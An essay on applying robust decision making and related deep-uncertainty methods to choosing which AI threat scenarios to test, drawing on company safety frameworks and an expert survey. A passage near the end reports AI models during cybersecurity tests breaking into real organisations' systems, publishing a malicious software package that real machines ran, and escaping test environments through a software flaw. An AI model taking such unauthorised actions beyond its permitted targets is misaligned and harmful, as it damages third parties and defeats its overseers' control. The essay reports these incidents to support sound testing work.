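# Robust decision making and other deep-uncertainty methods for choosing which AI threat scenarios to test

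## The problem of choosing AI threats to test under deep uncertainty

Before a company releases an advanced AI system, its staff and outside specialists usually test it for dangerous abilities and behaviour. They check whether it can break into computer networks, for example, or help someone make a biological weapon. Each test needs a threat scenario, which describes how something the system can do could lead to harm. Testers can think of far more scenarios than they have time to test, and experts disagree widely about how likely the harms are. Decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) is a family of methods for roughly this kind of choice, developed mainly in defence, water and climate planning. An analyst runs a plan through many possible futures and looks for the conditions in which it fails, without first settling how probable those futures are. The best known of these methods is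 robust decision making (RDM), which comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. For AI testers, the plan is a way of dividing limited testing effort among threat scenarios.

Testers have little time, access or money. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some now get days with a new model where they used to get weeks. They often share a single access point with other testers, and a cap on its use prevents them from running large evaluations before release. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which the AI system would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that to build it responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.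 A team that bought several would have much less money left to test for biological threats.

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, puts some figures on the time. An AI model compiled the list and its publisher only spot-checked it, so the entries deserve some caution. It gives the UK's AI Security Institute three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and the evaluator METR three weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 the summer before. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6, because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take too long.

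The team also has to choose when to test. In a recent incident, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, and is moving into that role itself. Such access would ease the shortage of time, but it would probably also lengthen the list of things worth testing.

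### Expected harm and worst case

Suppose a team has one week, enough for one thorough test, and two candidates. In the ransomware scenario, the AI system helps ordinary criminals lock hospital computers and demand payment. In the pandemic scenario, it helps a small group engineer a pathogen. Say that the ransomware attacks would kill 1,000 people and that everyone puts their probability at about 1 in 5, while the pandemic would kill 10 million. (The numbers are invented.)

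A common rule ranks threats by expected harm, which is the sum of each outcome's severity multiplied by its probability. The ransomware scenario has an expected harm of 200 deaths. For the pandemic, one expert puts the probability at 1 in 10,000, which gives 1,000 deaths and ranks the pandemic first. Another puts it at 1 in a million, which gives 10 deaths and ranks it last. The ranking depends on whether the true probability is above or below 1 in 50,000, and neither expert has a record of past cases that could settle it. Experts' actual estimates of AI risks also differ widely.

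Averaging the two estimates does not settle which threat to test, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average is about 1 in 20,000, so the pandemic's expected harm is about 505 deaths and the team tests the pandemic. But when estimates differ by factors of ten, many forecasters prefer the geometric mean (multiply the two and take the square root). That gives 1 in 100,000, or 100 expected deaths, and the team tests the ransomware.

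The other common rule ranks threats by the worst outcome each could lead to, and is related to the statistician Abraham Wald's rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. It requires no probability estimates, and it ranks the pandemic first, by 10 million to 1,000.

Ranking threats by their worst outcome leaves almost all of them tied at the top, because with enough imagination almost any threat can end in catastrophe. In the ransomware scenario, for example, the criminals' tool could spread from the hospitals to the power grid and cause a blackout that lasts all winter. A government could then blame a rival state and start a war that kills more people than the pandemic would have. Each step is possible. The budget will still force the team to stop testing at some point, but the rule gives no reason to stop there rather than elsewhere.

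Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, describes a conference panel at which cybersecurity leaders gave their nightmare scenarios. They named attacks on communications, the power grid and the financial system, combined with a physical attack. Schneier, a security specialist, objects that this kind of thinking treats the worst imaginable outcome as a certainty. Evans (2012), in *Nightmare Scenario*, takes up the objection and gives as an example the "1% doctrine" ascribed to the former American vice president Dick Cheney, which holds that a 1 per cent chance of some catastrophes calls for the same response as a certainty. A planner who follows it responds in the same way to a threat with a 1 per cent probability and one with a 90 per cent probability, and so discards the information that distinguishes them.

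Each rule has a stronger defence than this suggests. A defender of expected harm can point out that a team relies on probabilities even when it doesn't state them. If it wants to prevent as many deaths as it can and tests the pandemic first, it is acting as though the probability were above 1 in 50,000, and writing the number down at least lets a colleague challenge it. Decision analysis, the study of structured aids to choice, has long used probabilities that express someone's judgment rather than a measured frequency. The rule also lets a team drop a threat for a stated reason, since the expected harm can be small even for a very large harm if its probability is low enough. These points are right, but they help least in cases like the pandemic, where equally qualified people hold estimates that rank the threats in opposite orders.

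Chorev and Predd (2025), both of RAND, give the best defence of worst-case planning in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. They observe that national security leaders seldom choose their own crises. The September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an American administration's plans. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events, but they mostly had not planned for the hardest forms those forces might take, and they had to improvise. The essay's claim is milder than its title. It argues that leaders should be ready to adapt whether they are bullish or bearish about AI, because steps that look unnecessary today may look obvious afterwards. *Planning and Preparedness*, from RAND's centre on advanced AI, adds that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. The Washington think tank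 CNAS (2025) likewise holds that uncertainty does not excuse policymakers from taking precautions against the worst outcomes.

This is a strong argument for having plans but a weaker one for choosing which tests to run. A government can write a contingency plan with fairly little effort and set it aside until it is needed, whereas a tester who spends three days on one threat has three fewer days for the others. People who prepare for the worst also tend to narrow the list of threats before they begin. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the American government could detect and respond to AI-related threats, borrows from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, fields in which experts prepare without knowing what form a threat will take or when it will come. It concentrates on three "plausible" risk scenarios, including loss of control over an AI system.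 That is sensible, but "plausible" is a judgment about likelihood, and the study relies on it because severity alone could not narrow the list.

### Deep uncertainty and ordinary risk

In ordinary risk, the outcome is unknown, but the odds are known well enough that the parties accept them. A car insurer, for example, does not know which customers will crash this year, but it knows from many past policies roughly what share will, and a rival with its own records would arrive at much the same figure.

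Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the possible futures are. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* adds disagreement about how to value the outcomes. The pandemic scenario involves all of these. People dispute both its probability and its mechanism. Some think would-be makers of biological weapons are held back by a lack of knowledge, which an AI system could supply, while others think they are held back by a lack of laboratory skill, which an AI system can supply less easily. Polling the two camps more carefully would not produce a probability that both accept, because they disagree about how the harm comes about. Some people would also give a catastrophe on that scale more weight than the number of deaths alone implies, while others would not.

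The line between risk and deep uncertainty is blurry. Practitioners often use a five-level scale that runs from near certainty, through futures with known or at least ranked probabilities, to futures that people can describe but not rank, and finally to outcomes nobody has thought of. A tester's list will usually include threats from several levels. Criminals have attacked hospitals for years, so the ransomware scenario has something of a track record, though AI may be making it out of date. The pandemic scenario is one that people can describe but not rank. Ranking rules cannot help with threats nobody has thought of, because those threats are not on the list.

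Deep uncertainty does the most damage when a testing team has its experts settle on a probability for each threat and then calculates a testing plan from those probabilities. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank paper by Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014), calls this approach agreeing on assumptions. If the experts never settle, the team has either no plan or a plan that anyone who dislikes it can attack by casting doubt on the forecast, without discussing the plan itself. Kalra and colleagues note that deep uncertainty calls every supposedly optimal solution into question. A plan is optimal only under some set of assumptions, and here people disagree about the assumptions.

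RDM reverses the order, so that the parties agree on decisions instead. The team starts with testing plans that someone has proposed and runs each through many futures, where a future is one complete set of values for all the uncertain factors in a model. It then looks for what the failures have in common, repairs the plans, and considers likelihood only once it knows which likelihoods matter. The parties must eventually agree on a plan, but they may do so for different reasons. Someone who fears pathogens and someone who fears organised crime might both accept a testing week split four days to one between the two threats, if that split performs tolerably well under either view.

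RAND blames "predict-then-act" methods for overconfidence among experts and distrust among the public, and RAND's Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that they can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Even these advocates of reversing the order accept that a good forecast, where one exists, improves a decision. The reversed order also still requires judgment, because someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to run, and a careless choice can determine the result as much as a disputed probability would.

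### From combat models to robust decision making

The approach grew out of a dispute at RAND. In the early 1980s, the institute was putting a great deal of effort into computer simulations of combat to guide decisions about weapons and strategy. In April 1982, Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands, and a few days later a British task force sailed south. Everyone knew which forces each side had. RAND's sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the course of the war while the ships were still at sea. The modellers declined, explaining that their simulations were meant to give insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from models whose predictions nobody trusted.

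RDM's developers later concluded that the sceptics had posed the wrong challenge. Britain won, but it lost a ship to an unexpectedly effective anti-ship missile. A useful simulation would have helped the British decide which forces to bring and how to use them, and it might have done so without forecasting the outcome. They could not have worked out what to load from even perfect odds on who would win.

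Steven Bankes, a RAND researcher, worked out what such a use of models would involve. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, tells an invented story about military chiefs who commission the most realistic combat simulation ever built. It has several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs. Even on supercomputers, its operators can run only a few cases. Occasionally someone finds that a small change in an input changes the outcome of the battle, which distresses the people using the simulation to justify multi-million-dollar purchases. The project eventually becomes too unwieldy to continue, and work begins at once on its successor. Bankes argues that the project failed because its builders wanted predictions from a model that nobody could check against experiment.

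*Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) distinguishes two ways of using a model. A consolidative model combines the known facts and, once validated, can stand in for the real world. An exploratory model shows what follows from many different sets of assumptions, without favoring any of them. Each run is an experiment on the assumptions rather than a forecast. No one has a validated model of how an AI system's abilities lead to deaths, and no one will build one in the week before a release, so any modelling testers do will have to be exploratory.

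Bankes also advises analysts, who have too little money, staff or time to examine every plausible model, to look for cases that can settle an argument. One way is to grant the other side its best assumptions and check whether the conclusion still holds. If the lowest probability any expert would defend for the pandemic were 1 in 20,000, and not 1 in a million, its expected harm would be at least 500 deaths, compared with 200 for ransomware. The team could then test the pandemic first without settling the true probability. This doesn't work with the experts' current estimates, which fall on both sides of 1 in 50,000, the probability at which the two threats have equal expected harm. But the team has at least learned that disagreement affects the order only when it crosses that threshold, so it doesn't need to resolve whether the probability is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 5,000.

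In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes turned these ideas into a procedure in their book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They told analysts to consider as diverse a set of futures as they could, and to look for plans that do well across many of them, even if another plan is best in the future they most expect. The plans should change as new information comes in. Lempert and his colleagues wanted analysts to use the computer to help people deliberate, rather than to produce a final ranking.

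### What a middle path would have to do

Three of the methods are most relevant to choosing tests. In robust decision making, an analyst tests plans against many possible futures, describes where they fail, and revises them. In info-gap theory, the analyst starts with a best estimate and measures how wrong it can be before a plan misses its standard. In decision scaling, the analyst first finds the conditions at which a plan fails or the preferred choice changes, such as the 1-in-50,000 threshold above, and then assesses how likely those conditions are.

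A middle path between expected-harm and worst-case planning has to rank tests without firm probabilities, because a method that works only once experts agree on the odds is just another way of calculating expected harm. It also has to be able to justify leaving some threats out, or it amounts to worst-case planning.

Leaving threats out is probably the harder part. Physics and the historical record put some limits on how large a drop in rainfall a water planner has to consider, but AI scenarios have fewer such limits. If analysts include every future that someone can imagine, any plan that skips a threat will fail in some of them, and the team will end up with as many failures as the threats it first listed.

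## How AI threat scenarios are chosen for testing now

The largest AI companies drop most threats before anyone runs a test. Each publishes a safety framework that names the dangerous abilities it will look for in new models and the precautions it will take if it finds them. A company settles much of its testing plan when it chooses what to include in this framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind choose differently, and none gives a numerical probability for any threat.

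### What the companies track

OpenAI has the most explicit rule. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, gives five criteria for the capabilities the company tracks. The risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that a capability must meet all five. A risk is plausible if someone can trace a causal path from the AI system to the harm, and measurable if testers can build an evaluation that closely tracks the risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Net new" means that people could not have caused the same harm, at the same scale or cost, without advanced AI. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026,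 when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra.

Under these criteria, the engineered pandemic can qualify if both experts accept that a path to the harm exists, and they need not agree on whether its probability is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The hospital ransomware attack is far more likely but would probably not qualify, because criminals already carry out such attacks and 1,000 deaths falls short of "thousands". OpenAI does track cybersecurity, but with worse attacks in mind. The requirement that a threat be "plausible" is then needed to exclude far-fetched chains, such as the one that led from a locked hospital computer to a war, but OpenAI doesn't say how unlikely a path must be to be excluded.

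Measurability is an odd criterion because it depends on the state of the tests as well as on the threat. It excludes any ability that nobody yet knows how to test for, however dangerous. A good defence of the criterion is that a tester with one week learns little by spending it on something no test can detect. OpenAI also has a partial remedy, a second list of "Research Categories" that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. The company is developing threat models and tests for these categories, which include sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats.

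Persuasion is on neither list. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI had removed mass manipulation from it. OpenAI now deals with mass manipulation through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A slow change in public opinion fits the fifth criterion badly, because the harm is not instantaneous and it is hard to say when it becomes irremediable.

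Anthropic starts from severity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, deals with catastrophic risks, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It sets four thresholds:

- help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training
- help with new chemical or biological weapons for a well-funded team, where the damage could match or exceed that of COVID-19
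- sabotage by misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, in high-stakes settings
- automation of research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself

Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks or mass manipulation. The company does not present the policy as comprehensive, and it handles other concerns through its usage rules and its research on social effects.

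Severity is not the only consideration, though. In the fourth category, Anthropic's evaluations cover only AI research for now, partly because it is "more tractable to assess" than the other fields, so measurability matters here too. The company also argues that if AI systems sped up AI research, all the other threats could develop very quickly. This effect on other threats seems a good reason to test for it first, and a ranking that scores each threat separately would leave it out. Anthropic leaves the criteria for choosing which threats the policy covers to the risk reports that it has undertaken to publish every three to six months.

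Google DeepMind relies more openly on likelihood. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers the domains where the company's early research suggests that severe or significant risks "may be most likely to arise". For each domain, staff write specific scenarios, identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause the harm, and set the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. Tests then measure how close a new model is to that threshold. A model reaches the biological weapons threshold if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add "expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

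That is the language of expected harm, but without numbers. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and an outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the company for still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The method also omits any path that staff did not foresee, although the company says it keeps looking for new domains.

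Google DeepMind uses a stricter standard for misalignment. A model reaches that threshold when the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. OpenAI used nearly the same words about Astra. Both companies therefore lean towards worst-case planning once a threat is on the list, but a threat gets onto the list because somebody judges it likely or plausible enough.

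### What the European code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, limits this choice for the companies that sign it. They must assess four risks regardless of their own criteria: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI systems; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks that are specific to the most capable models, could significantly affect the European market, and could spread at scale. These criteria concern severity and reach more than probability.

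For each risk it identifies, a company must then write scenarios. The company decides how many to write and in how much detail, so long as both are appropriate. It then models the risk and estimates the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words. So the code calls for probabilities, but mostly after the company has chosen its scenarios, and an answer like "low" can satisfy it. The code has no rule for dividing testing time among the scenarios. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices align with the code and with a Californian law.

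| Threat | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | European code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Threshold | Threshold | Required |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | None | Threshold | Required |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | None | Threshold | Required |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Threshold | Not one of the four |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Partly under research | Threshold | Threshold | Required |
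| Mass manipulation | Outside the framework | None | Exploratory threshold | Required |

The companies' lists agree on chemical and biological weapons and differ most on manipulation. They differ at least partly because the companies apply different criteria. Different probability estimates don't appear to be the reason, since none of the companies publishes one.

All of these criteria determine whether a threat qualifies for testing. A team can use them to justify leaving a threat out, which is hard to do with worst-case planning. But they don't help a team decide how to divide one week among six qualifying threats.

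### What 272 experts estimated

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues set out to supply the missing probabilities. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. It began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, nine worked for companies that build the most advanced models, and the panel also included staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes.

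The experts considered 24 risks, from toxic content to weapons. The list came from an earlier project that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can interpret.

In its published question, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" for each risk in the five years to 2030. Experts were to assume business as usual, meaning that organisations and governments would carry on as they were and add no new precautions specific to AI. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic.

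A catastrophe meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm, such as the collapse of infrastructure across a continent or a lasting authoritarian takeover, in one of eight other areas. Experts were told to use the highest level that applied, so a risk needed to reach the top level in only one area.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years. When they assumed that companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, their average estimates stayed above 10 per cent for five risks and at 5 per cent or more for all 24.

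Saeri and colleagues note that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That may be a good argument for regulation, but a tester who applied the standard would still have to choose among 18 risks. Saeri and colleagues use 10 per cent only as a reference level, and warn that small changes in the definitions could move individual risks above or below it.

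The definition also groups together very unequal harms. Treating 1 million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion implies a value of $100,000 per life, while American regulators use figures in the millions. The authors suggest that a lasting authoritarian takeover may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

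### How far the experts disagreed

These are the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The last column shows the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical expert's estimate was from the average.

| Risk | Experts in the field | Average severity | Average chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Approximate spread between experts |
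|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 27 points |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 20 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 29 points |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 29 points |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 20 points |

The spreads are not in the study, but they can be estimated roughly from its other figures. For dangerous capabilities, the interval is 9.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. Multiplying that by the square root of 120, the number of experts, gives a spread of about 27 points. If some experts did not rate the risk in the final round, the true spread is a little smaller.

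A spread of 27 points around an average of 21.5 is very wide, given that nobody can answer less than zero. Suppose four experts in five said 8 per cent and the fifth said 75. They would produce about the same average and the same spread, and yet not one of them would believe the average. (The split is invented; the real answers were surely less tidy.)

The intervals in the table show how precisely the study measured the panel's average, so the narrower ones don't necessarily mean that the experts agreed. Adding more experts would shrink the intervals even if the panel disagreed just as much. With 10,000 experts and the same spread, the interval for dangerous capabilities would be about one point wide.

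Saeri and colleagues describe the same pattern. The experts' overall severity scores cluster around "substantial", but the experts "diverge sharply" over how much probability to give to catastrophe. They disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, which have no track record to base estimates on, than about risks that do, such as cybercrime. On misalignment, some thought the danger implausible with current designs because AI systems have no goals of their own, while others thought it unlikely but rapidly catastrophic if it occurred. Disagreements like this remained after three rounds in which the experts read one another's reasons.

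On the study's five-point scale, a catastrophe counts for only two points more than a "substantial" harm, which in deaths means between 1 and 99, but it involves at least 10,000 times as many deaths. A ranking by expected deaths would therefore depend almost entirely on the probability of catastrophe, which is the figure the experts disagree about most. In the invented panel, the majority would expect at least 80,000 deaths from the risk and the minority at least 750,000.

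### Whether rough estimates can separate the top from the bottom

A defender of expected harm could reasonably reply that choosing what to test doesn't require exact probabilities, and that disputed estimates are good enough if they separate the worst threats from the mildest. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) takes roughly this approach to the study, reporting that five risks "stood out with higher probabilities".

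The figures partly support the reply. Four of the five risks in the table have intervals entirely above 10 per cent, while six of the 24 risks have averages below 10 per cent. Someone who accepts the panel's averages therefore has a reason to test for dangerous capabilities before any of those six, and can perhaps drop the six, which make up a quarter of the list.

The estimates separate the risks within the top group much less well. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics are 4.9 points apart, only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, so chance could easily explain the gap. The 8.7-point gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is probably real.

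The choice of measure even affects which risks make the top five. The study ranks risks by average severity, which puts false information fifth. But the experts gave misalignment about a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 12.8 per cent for false information, so ranking by the chance of catastrophe would produce a different top five.

The probabilities of the ranked risks also span a narrow range. No risk fell below 5 per cent even with precautions in place, so under business as usual the most likely risk is at most about four times as likely as the least likely one. The highest level of harm runs from 1 million deaths to human extinction, a factor of about 8,000. A tester who thought that a risk near the bottom of the ranking could kill ten times as many people as one near the top would have to swap their order.

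With pragmatic precautions, the 24 risks lie between about 5 and 12 per cent, and their ranking changes. Competitive dynamics drops from 16.6 to 7 per cent, while environmental harm, at 12 per cent, now ties with dangerous capabilities and weapons. So to rank the risks, a tester also has to guess what governments and other companies will do.

The specialists may have overestimated every risk. They had no proven record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be unusually worried about them. Overestimating every risk by the same amount would matter little here, since the ranking would stay the same. But different experts rated different risks, and those who study weapons may not exaggerate by the same amount as those who study toxic content.

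All the experts answered one question about the whole list, which asked them to pick the three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of the experts. If the experts had picked at random, about 12.5 per cent would have chosen each risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure and 20th by severity.

A more basic problem for testers is that a test of a single model cannot measure some of the risks near the top of the ranking, such as competition between developers and the concentration of power. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk was, so a high place on their list is not by itself a reason to spend testing time on it. This makes OpenAI's insistence that risks be measurable look more reasonable.

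The categories are also much broader than test scenarios. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both national programmes for autonomous weapons and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. It includes both the hospital ransomware and the engineered pandemic, so a team that accepted every figure in the study would learn that the category deserves attention, but not which of the two scenarios to test.

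## Stating the testing decision and building the set of possible futures

Robust decision making starts with a written statement of the decision, which RAND's analysts organize in a framing table called XLRM. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, which are factors that affect the result but that the decision makers can't control. L stands for levers, the actions available to them. R stands for relationships, usually a computer model of how actions and uncertain factors produce results. M stands for the measures of success.

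*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) uses XLRM to study whether more greenery would reduce stress in Copenhagen. Vegetation is a lever because the city can plant trees. Crowding can weaken the effect, and the city has much less control over it, so it is an uncertainty. The measure is stress, and the relationships come from a model of people's emotional responses in an outdoor experiment in Lisbon.

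Testers could fill in the same table. Suppose a team has 8 units of testing effort to divide between two threats. In threat A, criminals use an AI model for cyberattacks. In threat B, the model is working as an agent, carrying out a long task on its own, and exceeds its instructions. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Heading | For a testing team in general | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain factors (X) | How much harm each threat would do, how quickly criminals take up the model, how well safeguards hold | Harm weights a and b, each from 0 to 100 |
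| Available actions (L) | Ways of dividing the testing effort | Splits of 8 units between A and B |
| Relationships (R) | How testing leads to fixes, and fixes to less harm | Every 2 units spent on a threat halve the harm from it that slips through |
| Measures of success (M) | Harm that remains after release | A plan fails if remaining harm exceeds 30 |

The weights a and b are the harm each threat would cause if nobody tested for it, on an arbitrary scale. The team doesn't know either weight. An even plan spends 4 units on each threat, which halves each harm twice and leaves a total of a/4 + b/4. A plan that spends 6 units on A and 2 on B leaves a/8 + b/2. When a is 80 and b is 20, the even plan leaves 25 and the 6-and-2 plan leaves 20, so both succeed. When a is 20 and b is 80, the even plan still leaves 25, but the 6-and-2 plan leaves 42.5 and fails.

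A team filling in the table has to make choices that it could avoid with a plain list of threats. Whether a factor belongs under X or L depends on who is doing the analysis. A company can decide which safeguards its model will have at release, but an outside evaluator can't and has to treat them as uncertain. The team also needs a basis for the standard of 30. It could start from a figure like OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, though OpenAI set that threshold to decide which abilities to track.

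The entry under relationships is the weakest. A water planner can fill it with a river model based on years of measurements, but the halving rule is a guess about how often testers find a problem, how often the company then fixes it, and how much harm the fix prevents. A team that distrusts the guess can move the rate to X and let it vary along with a and b.

### The assumptions that would sink a plan

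Somebody has to notice that the rate is an assumption before it can be moved to X. Before RAND had RDM, its researchers developed a procedure for finding such assumptions, called Assumption-Based Planning, for the US Army. The Army's planners had been extending current trends up to 30 years ahead. Then the Soviet bloc collapsed, and national security planners had to revise or replace their plans at short notice.

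*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as a claim about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations. An assumption is important if its failure would force the organisation to change its plans significantly. Planners list the important assumptions, then work out which could plausibly fail within the period the plan covers.

Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the procedure with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes that the guest is free on Friday. This assumption is "load-bearing" because the plan fails without it. It is also vulnerable if the dinner is a first date, but fairly safe if it is for a spouse's birthday. When an assumption is both load-bearing and vulnerable, planners name signposts, or observable signs that it is failing, such as a forecast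 of rain. They also look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold (booking the table), and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure (arranging to borrow a neighbour's car).

Some of the most dangerous assumptions are never written down. In late 2000, Dewar's team pointed out to a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume an endless economic boom. He was a little surprised but agreed that it would be prudent to think about a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

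Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in 2026 depended on the false assumption that the test machines had no internet access. In these tests, a Claude model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company told the models they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the exercises, had left the machines connected to the internet without either company knowing. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in July, it found three incidents in which models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

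In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In a third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

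Anthropic runs these exercises to find out how good its models are at cyberattacks, so they test for something like threat A, but here they led to something close to threat B.

Anthropic had written the assumption into the models' instructions as a fact about the set-up, and apparently nobody checked it carefully enough. The company later listed measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, and they fit Dewar's categories well. Validating every path to the internet before the tests began would have been a shaping action. Real-time monitoring of the logs would have given staff a signpost, namely traffic to outside addresses. Telling the models exactly which systems they could attack would have been a hedging action, since that limit would have applied even with the connection open.

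The sorting is easy with hindsight, and it doesn't prove that a planning exercise in the spring would have caught the problem. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The two companies' assumptions also failed differently. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, whereas Anthropic's used access that was already there. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to list the ways an assumption could fail. A team that worried only about models breaking out would have had little reason to check whether the connection was already open.

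People can also agree that an assumption failed but disagree about what the failure means. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reasoned as though the systems they attacked were simulated. By September, it had instead concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that their behaviour was reckless. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

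A team would fill in the relationships differently depending on which reading it accepted. On the July reading, closing the connection removes most of the danger. On the September reading, the behaviour could recur elsewhere even after the connection is closed, and threat B deserves more of the testing effort. If the team can't decide between the readings, an analyst can build both versions of the model and treat the choice between them as another uncertain factor.

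### Sampling the futures

Once the table is complete, the analyst needs futures to run the plans through. In the example, a future is a value for a and a value for b. The obvious method is to set a range for each factor and try every combination of evenly spaced values. With ten values per factor, that takes 100 runs for two factors but 10 billion for ten factors.

Analysts therefore usually take a sample, and a common choice is the Latin hypercube. To get five futures, an analyst divides the range of each factor into five equal intervals and draws exactly one value from each. The analyst then combines the values of a and b at random. One such sample looks like this:

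| Future | a | b | Even plan leaves | 6-and-2 plan leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 71 | 21.0 | 37.1 (fails) |
| 2 | 34 | 8 | 10.5 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 52 | 95 | 36.8 (fails) | 54.0 (fails) |
| 4 | 66 | 27 | 23.3 | 21.8 |
| 5 | 90 | 49 | 34.8 (fails) | 35.8 (fails) |

The even plan fails in two of the five futures and the 6-and-2 plan in three. The sampling method used here can't put all five values of a in the lower half of its range, as purely random draws might have.

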